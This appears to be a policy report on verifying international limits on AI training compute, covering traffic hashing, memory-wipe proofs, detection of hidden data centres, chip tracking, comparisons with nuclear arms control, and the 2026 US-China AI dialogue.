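Lucid has so far published targets but no results. It aims to detect any unauthorised move of the chips and any traffic above an agreed level, fix every serious flaw that the attackers find, and estimate computing from power use to within 10 percent. That accuracy would be a respectable start on 16 chips but not enough for a treaty. In the earlier example of a data centre that does 10^26 operations a month, a 10 percent error is 10^25 operations, ten times the most that MIRI's draft agreement would allow for a whole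 training run.

Lucid says that this equipment is not treaty-grade and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that the basic calculations for reruns had advanced well but that almost none of the work needed to turn them into a working system had. Amodo rated the security of the rerun computers, the installation of taps and the physical protection of sites as not on track, and attack tests on reruns as not started. Both firms build this kind of equipment and have reason to be optimistic about it, which makes their negative assessments more credible. Lucid hopes key parts of the technology will pass attack tests within 18 months.

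### Recording what crosses the cables

To check that a host has declared all its jobs, inspectors could tap the data centre's cables and keep a hash, or digital fingerprint, of everything that passes. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether ordinary equipment is fast enough, using a 400-gigabit-per-second cable and a server with a 32-core processor.

Networks send data in packets, and small packets are harder to handle because the server has to fingerprint more of them. When the engineers timed the calculation without a network attached, the fastest method kept up at every packet size. With live traffic, the faster methods fingerprinted every packet that arrived when packets were 1,500 bytes, a common size on ordinary networks, but they all fell behind and lost packets at 512 bytes. At 64 bytes, the smallest size, a full cable would carry 595 million packets a second, which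 was more than the engineers could generate for a test. A specialised Nvidia network processor, which they had hoped might do better, reached only 162 gigabits a second.

A gap in the record matters because inspectors cannot later ask to see traffic that the tap missed. Amodo thinks a server with more cores, or a chip wired for this one task, might close the gap. Cankaya estimates that mid-range chips wired this way could fingerprint traffic at 800 gigabits a second, but Amodo has not yet tried them. The newest data centres are installing cables that carry 1,600 gigabits a second.

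Amodo's set-up would also need something like a full server on every cable. If it recorded one 16-byte fingerprint for each 1,500-byte packet, a cable running at full capacity would produce about 45 terabytes of fingerprints a day.

The host would also have to store the original traffic for as long as the agreement required. Cankaya and colleagues note that when a chatbot sends its answer one token at a time, each token comes with about 200 bytes of overhead. A data centre that sent out a million tokens a second would have to store about 17 terabytes of overhead a day, in addition to the tokens themselves.

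Nobody has built the proposed secure gateway yet. Its designers expect a demonstration model to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts. The gateway would monitor only the cables that connect the building to the outside, so it would not detect a secret computing job, but it is meant to stop the job's results from getting out. The designers also assume that guards or sensors ensure there are no other connections out of the building.

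### Emptying the memory

Even if inspectors record every cable, a host might keep an undeclared model on its machines between inspections. Inspectors could ask the host to wipe the machines, but they would need proof that it had done so.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests a way to prove that no AI model is hidden in a computer's memory. The inspectors send a short starting number, and the host's computers fill their entire memory with random-looking data calculated from it. The inspectors then ask for the values stored at random places. They allow about a thousandth of a second for each reply, which is enough time to look up a value but not to recalculate it. If the replies are right, the inspectors' data must fill the memory, leaving no room for anything else.

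The engineers first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes. They have not wiped one of Nvidia's GB200 systems, but they measured how fast an H200 and a server processor could do the calculations, and from this estimated that wiping one GB200 tray would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks. With the disks, it could take more than 24 hours, because the test disk slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed after the first few gigabytes. They also corrected their first published times, which had left out part of what makes the method secure.

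A monthly wipe would take up about 0.1 percent of a data centre's working time if it lasted 43 minutes, and 3.3 percent if it lasted 24 hours, which is equivalent to leaving 3,300 of 100,000 chips switched off. All the machines have to be wiped at once, because otherwise the host could move data between them. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo does not yet know how to wipe it.

### How large a hidden data centre would be

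All these methods need access to the building. To find an undeclared data centre, other states would have to notice the building, its electricity supply or the missing chips.

How noticeable a hidden site would be depends on how much computing it does and how quickly. The estimates below use the chip from the earlier example, which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. They assume that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

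| Training run | Chips needed to finish in a year | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 80 | 0.1 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | 800 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 10^26 operations | 8,000 | 11 megawatts |
| 10^27 operations | 80,000 | 110 megawatts |

A site that draws 110 megawatts uses as much electricity as about 90,000 American homes. It needs large power lines or its own generators, and nearly all of that energy leaves the building as heat. A foreign intelligence service would have a good chance of noticing it, but might still have to work out whether the building was a data centre or a factory. The 80 chips at the other end of the table need no more power than an ordinary office building. Satellites would therefore help enforce a limit of 10^27 operations but would be nearly useless for one of 10^24. Newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity, so the sites needed to reach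 these limits will shrink.

The best public evidence on spotting data centres comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that looks for them in the United States. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's team uses satellite images, building permits and other local documents to estimate each site's cost and power and infer its owner. In a note quoted in a Poliverso post, the team concludes that 110,000 GB200 chips are running at one site, based on turbines that look connected, batteries that look finished and a tweet about it by Elon Musk.

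Epoch estimated that in November 2025 its map covered 15 percent of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Most of the rest was probably not hidden, since the team was still expanding its search. The figure shows that even data centres nobody is trying to conceal take a lot of work to find. A government searching for data centres would have better satellites and its own spies, but a state hiding one would not publish building permits and presumably would not post about it on social media.

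### Following the chips

Sales records offer another way to check a country's declared chips, because few companies make advanced ones. If the records showed that a country had received 500,000 chips and inspectors could find only 460,000, the country would have to explain the other 40,000. But as with the IAEA's material balance, a small percentage of a large total can be a lot. If 1 percent of the nearly 4 million processors that Nvidia shipped in 2023 went missing, those 40,000 chips could finish a run of 10^24 operations in 17 hours and one of 10^26 in about ten weeks.

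The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but some chips have been smuggled. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^24 operations in under a week. Such cases show that thousands of chips can leave the legal market, but they don't show how many shipments the authorities missed.

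*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that export rules provide no reliable way to track where chips end up. Sellers know their first customer, but a chip may change hands several times after that. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that chips that accurately reported their location would also help honest owners, who could easily prove that they had not passed any on to a banned buyer.

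The usual proposal for verifying a chip's location is to time its reply to a distant server, but this fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead. In small tests, they recognised chips they had measured before with up to 100 percent accuracy. A worldwide system would have to tell millions of chips apart, and even an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 400 mistakes among 4 million chips.

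Locating chips this way also requires the owner to keep them connected. If a chip stops responding, inspectors can't tell whether it is broken, in storage or in use in a secret data centre.

In the United States, interest in the technology has come mainly from efforts to stop smuggling. Congressman Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, called for circuits that prove where a chip is and for licences that expire after a set time. He also wants countries to cooperate on licensing the chips.

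China has objected to such features. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

China understandably worries that a chip that reports its position to an American company could help an enemy find a data centre, and that a licence that expires could let a foreign government shut the data centre down. Under a treaty, both countries would have to accept the same location checks. Chinese engineers would face the authentication problem again, because they would need to satisfy themselves that a circuit in an American-designed chip with billions of transistors could do nothing except check location.

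## Expert comparisons: what carries over from arms control to AI

Analysts who compare arms control with AI draw opposite lessons from the nuclear record. Some point out that rivals opened their missile bases to each other, while others point out that there were only a handful of treaties, which took decades to negotiate and have mostly ended.

### Baker's case for qualified optimism

In 2023, Baker made one of the fullest cases for treating nuclear arms control as a precedent for verifying AI agreements, mostly while working as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. The argument covers only rules on training large AI models, which inspectors would check through features built into the chips. Baker argues that, with preparation, verifying these rules would face no foreseeable obstacle worse than those that nuclear treaties overcame. Baker counts an obstacle as manageable if a nuclear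 inspection system faced a similar or greater one, governments adopted that system anyway, and it then had a strong record.

The first obstacle is secrecy, since companies and governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are or let foreigners near them. But nearly all states tell the IAEA where their nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. States have also let inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuge designs. Baker cites a 1998 IAEA history that found no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970.

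Baker estimates that inspections of large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. This is plausible, since the IAEA's yearly safeguards budget is roughly a twentieth of the price of 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each. Good staff could be expensive, though. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* puts the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But even paying each of the 232 inspectors in Shavit's estimate $1 million a year would cost less than a tenth as much as those chips. The cost of designing secure chip features is harder to predict, and Baker says only that research could in theory bring it down.

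The third obstacle is law and custom. Baker suggests starting with a limited system and strengthening it later, as the IAEA did. Its safeguards covered only research reactors at first, then all declared plants and, after Iraq, undeclared ones. In the early years, states would have considered unannounced inspections an intolerable breach of sovereignty. The IAEA could adopt some improvements, such as new instruments, by majority vote, but changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer and still do not cover every state. Baker therefore wants an AI inspectorate to have flexible powers from the start.

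Experts whom Baker cites say that the negotiators of the original safeguards expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants and thought that most states could not master the technology. By 1991 neither assumption held. An AI treaty based on the assumption that only enormous data centres can train dangerous models could become outdated in the same way.

Much of Baker's argument depends on the qualifier "with preparation", because inspectors would first need a secure, affordable way to check chips without exposing the owner's data. Engineers have since tested parts of such a system, but nobody has shown that a complete one could withstand a hostile state. If somebody solves this technical problem, Baker's comparison suggests that there are precedents for dealing with the other obstacles.

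### A clean record that did not last

Baker reviews three of the strongest nuclear verification systems and finds no known major failure in any of them: IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, US-Russian inspections, and the test ban's monitoring network. By one count he cites, seven states have pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but nearly all did so under the older safeguards. The test ban network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

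Baker acknowledges that some of these systems have rarely faced a serious attempt to cheat. The Additional Protocol is "nearly untested" against secret weapons work, because Iran is the only state known to have come close to a weapons programme while applying it. Neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried to build forces far above the treaty limits, so nobody knows how well inspectors would have coped if one had.

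Since 2023, no clear case has emerged of one of these systems missing a major violation. But US-Russian inspections have ended, and Iran has shut inspectors out of nearly all its declared nuclear facilities. The IAEA noticed and reported each loss of access in Iran but could not reverse it.

Baker's claim about detection therefore still holds, but it is a weaker reason for optimism than it was. It concerns how well inspectors noticed violations while they had access, and we can infer little from it about how long governments would let them stay. Even if inspectors missed nothing, a state could comply with an AI agreement for years, build up a large stock of declared chips, and then expel the inspectors and start a forbidden training run.

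### Definitions and tolerable doubt

Panda and McKeon, who both have experience in nuclear policy, think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, both domestic and international, and expect the same for AI. They still advise experts to start the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. The test ban supports this advice, since the seismologists in Geneva began their work 20 years before states signed the treaty. The warhead detectors are a less encouraging example, because no treaty has used them.

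Panda and McKeon also stress that definitions are tedious but critical. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations. A company trains a model with 6 × 10^23 operations, saves it, and later trains the saved version with another 6 × 10^23. The company has broken the limit if the treaty defines both rounds of training as a single run, because they total 1.2 × 10^24 operations, but not if it defines them as separate runs.

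Negotiators could close this gap by counting all the training that went into a model. But the company could then use 10^25 operations to have an older model write excellent training material, and only 9 × 10^23 to train a new model on it. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count the operations used to write the material.

New START's negotiators avoided a similar problem by counting every re-entry vehicle as one warhead, whatever was inside. An equally blunt rule for AI, counting every operation on a large group of chips, would be easier to verify but would also restrict climate models and other harmless work.

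Their other main principle is to avoid worst-case thinking. Governments facing a dangerous technology and an uncertain opponent tend to plan for the worst, as American planners did with a Soviet first strike. If they demand verification that rules out every imaginable way of cheating, they will never reach an agreement.

This is good advice when the parties can survive a missed violation. A few extra Russian warheads would not have changed the military balance much. AI experts disagree about whether the same is true of a single secret training run, and experience with nuclear arms control cannot settle the question. Those at MIRI who fear that one such run could lead to human extinction will want much stricter verification than experts who expect it to give a rival a few months' advantage.

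### The attack on the nuclear analogy

Panda is more sceptical in a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay written with the nuclear policy scholar Christopher LaRoche (the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika published it in Russian). They argue that nuclear history can inspire AI governance but cannot serve as a template. Inspectors can track nuclear material far better than the components of AI. Governments built nuclear weapons and still control them, whereas private companies build most AI and move faster than states can regulate. AI also has many more uses.

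They think admirers give the nuclear order too much credit as well. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to have the bomb and built it. Luck also helped prevent nuclear war, for example during the Cuban missile crisis, when a Soviet submarine nearly used a nuclear torpedo.

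This argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the IAEA kept the number of nuclear-armed states at nine and that a copy of it could do the same for AI. It is weaker against Baker, who claims only that the best inspection systems detected the serious violations we know about. Panda and LaRoche also oversimplify some of the history. They say that Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme, but most of Iraq's secret work came after the 1981 strike and ended only with the Gulf War.

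AI models are much harder to track than plutonium, but the difference is smaller for advanced chips because so few companies can make them. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* disputes the idea that nuclear technology came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most proliferation crises were arguments about where that line was, and states adopted the safeguards they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that the nuclear comparison remains useful partly because it shows which approaches failed.

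### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) starts from a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare any large training run in advance and let the other side monitor it, but neither would have to stop training. Each would get some warning of what its rival was doing. Daley thinks both might want this if they expected any lead to be temporary. If a lead could become permanent, the country in front would have little reason to give it away.

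Even this agreement could get caught in a feedback loop. To confirm the size of a run, monitors might ask for data on how many chips a site has and how busy they are. The same data could show a rival how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. AI makes this worse because it can combine years of small disclosures with satellite images, job advertisements and power records. The host therefore releases less data, which leaves more doubt. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and worries the host further. Daley argues that a technically stronger monitor can therefore leave less room for agreement.

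During the Cold War, better satellites gave each side more assurance without the other's help, so Daley's loop applies mainly to information that the other side has to hand over. The INF negotiators escaped a version of the loop by accepting narrower inspections and some remaining risk of cheating. So the loop can stop if leaders accept some doubt, but no AI negotiation has got far enough to show whether they would.

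Daley proposes two ways to slow the loop. The first is "filterability", meaning the host can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. An information barrier does this for one measurement, but Daley wants it for the whole system, including what a rival could infer by combining many individually harmless answers. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six small verification tasks, but not in a system under attack by a state.

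The second is for a trusted panel to test possible ways of cheating before negotiations get stuck on them. Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban argued that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but they assumed ideal geology and construction. A panel could estimate how hard such a trick would be and publish its conclusions without giving instructions. Daley acknowledges that this would not help if the two governments distrusted the panel.

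### What the treaty data show

In April 2026, Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre gathered about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and students to analyse its treaty database for two days. The event produced three short studies. They provide numbers, whereas most of the debate relies on a few famous cases, but two days left little time to check the numbers.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied who carries out inspections, using 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. States inspect each other in 95 percent of cases under bilateral treaties, while inspectors from an international organisation do the work in 47 percent of cases under multilateral treaties. These organisations use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

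The study concludes that a worldwide AI treaty would need its own inspectorate. By the same reasoning, a treaty between only the United States and China would probably use American and Chinese inspectors. The 95 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Washington and Moscow negotiated many of the bilateral treaties and reused rules from earlier treaties in later ones.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score gives most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, somewhat less to automatic triggers and coverage of the weapon's whole life cycle, and less still to independent inspectors and provisions on satellites.

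| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the biological convention is an exception. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. In their view, the top-scoring treaties did well because both superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks.

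That fits the first three agreements but not the fourth, because the Iran deal subjected only Iran to inspection. The superpowers were also fairly equal when they negotiated the biological convention, yet it included no inspections. Symmetry may help, but these cases suggest it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The scores also depend on the chosen weights, and they measure what a treaty provides for, not how many violations inspectors caught. For AI, according to the study, reporting duties and agreed triggers for inspections will probably be much more feasible than deep access to models and data.

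The third study is more pessimistic. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The study suggests that a coalition of willing states could write rules for autonomous weapons without waiting for the great powers, as happened with cluster munitions. The cluster munitions treaty has 111 signatories, but they do not include the United States, Russia or China. The same approach would not help much with declarations of AI chips, because the declarations that matter most are those of the two leading AI powers.

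### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. They propose an AI inspectorate that could act without an accusation. It would continuously monitor electricity data, chip exports, cloud computing use and any information operators volunteered. If the data showed an unusual amount of computing, an inspection would follow automatically.

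This would remove a weakness of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but false alarms could be a problem. Suppose the inspectorate checks 1,000 data centres once a month and each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. It would send inspectors to compliant sites 120 times a year. If there were also two violations that year and the system flagged both, only 2 of 122 alarms would be genuine.

If false alarms are frequent enough that an honest data centre can expect an unplanned visit every eight years or so, its operator has no reason to take a visit as an insult. But every visit costs money and reveals some information about the site, and a cheater who knows what level triggers a visit can stay just below it.

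Political disputes would also shift to the trigger level, since a government that feared inspections would push for a high one. Still, governments might find it easier to argue about a number in advance than to accuse a particular country later.

### Do chips track danger as fissile material does?

Building a nuclear bomb requires fissile material, and Baker notes that obtaining it is the hardest step. The amount needed changes little over time. The IAEA can therefore count plutonium and be fairly confident that it is counting the right thing.

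The link between chips and dangerous AI is looser, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If the number needed halves every year, then after three years a limit of 10^25 operations would allow models as good as those that once needed 8 × 10^25. The nuclear equivalent would be a significant quantity of plutonium that shrank from 8 kg to 1 kg in three years. In the earlier example of 200 containers with 0.8 kg each, inspectors would then have to open 137 containers instead of 42.

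Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities by doing more computing when it answers a question, without a new training run. Daley still thinks training is worth monitoring for now, because a large run needs enough chips and power to be visible and leaves evidence before the model is finished.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast AI chips with sarin, which has no civilian use, so inspectors need only check whether it is present. Thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas, is a fairer comparison. OPCW inspectors check what a plant does with it. AI inspectors would likewise have to check how chips are used, but they would also have to judge whether the resulting model was dangerous, and the methods for that are still poor.

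### Can inspectors see enough without learning secrets?

Baker and Daley both want equipment that shows whether a party is complying and reveals nothing else. If engineers can build it, it would keep the owner's data and code secret, which is most of what companies worry about.

Declarations can themselves reveal sensitive information. Suppose a laboratory has to report each large training run before it begins. A rival that sees one run start in March and stop in April, and a similar one start in May, can guess that the first run failed. No information barrier can prevent this, because the rival needs to know about the runs to verify the agreement. New START's notifications also told each side when the other's missiles went in for maintenance, and both governments accepted that. AI companies in a close commercial race might be less willing to accept such disclosures.

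The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that inspectors should be experts from countries without leading AI laboratories, such as Australia, because they have no laboratory of their own to favour and no use for a rival's methods. It concedes that Beijing would probably not see an American ally as neutral. Trusted inspectors would make deliberate spying less likely, but the two governments could still infer just as much from the declarations.

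### Would detection come in time?

A late inspection can still find a hidden missile because the missile still exists. But Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the discovery provides information too late to serve as a warning.

How much time inspectors have depends on the limit. The 100,000-chip data centre described earlier would need nearly ten months for a run of 10^27 operations, about a month for 10^26 and seven hours for 10^24. A host can delay chemical weapons inspectors for four and a half days, which would be tolerable for the largest of these runs but far too long for the smallest.

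Most of the successes in nuclear verification would therefore be too slow for AI. Even the few months that inspectors needed to expose North Korea's false declaration are longer than many training runs.

Daley concludes that AI monitoring has to be continuous, with visits as a backup, as do Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Daley would also have governments agree in advance on penalties, such as extra inspections or a loss of market access, so that they don't have to start negotiating after an alarm. Continuous monitoring works only at declared sites, so a hidden data centre might still go unnoticed until its model was in use.

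### Will governments accept it?

The best current evidence is the dialogue between the United States and China. The two countries held their first talks on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Trump and President Xi then met at the White House and agreed to continue the talks. The American statement called this the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

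None of this includes verification or enforcement, so War on the Rocks treats it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. Such measures can be useful for a long time. In 2016, President Obama used a hotline dating from 1963 to warn Russia about election interference. They are also easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement of this kind.

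Even the incident channel needs preparation. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the technology analyst Paul Triolo, who says each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree which ones to pass on. A likely example is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides were setting up the channel and expected to compare how they test advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December, there was still no public report that the separate November meeting had taken place.

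When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that AI should never take major military action on its own, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or what counts as a major action. In the same week, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips.

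According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Trump has also said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. Another difficulty, according to Panda and LaRoche, is that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political pressure. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda 2026) calls governing AI at home the more urgent task.

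Domestic rules would help with verification too, because a government cannot declare training runs that its own companies do not report to it. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue from earlier US-Chinese military talks that a dialogue can last if meetings are regular and the subject stays narrow. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline 24 years before they signed the INF Treaty, which allowed inspections, so a warning channel can come first, though AI negotiators may not have that long.
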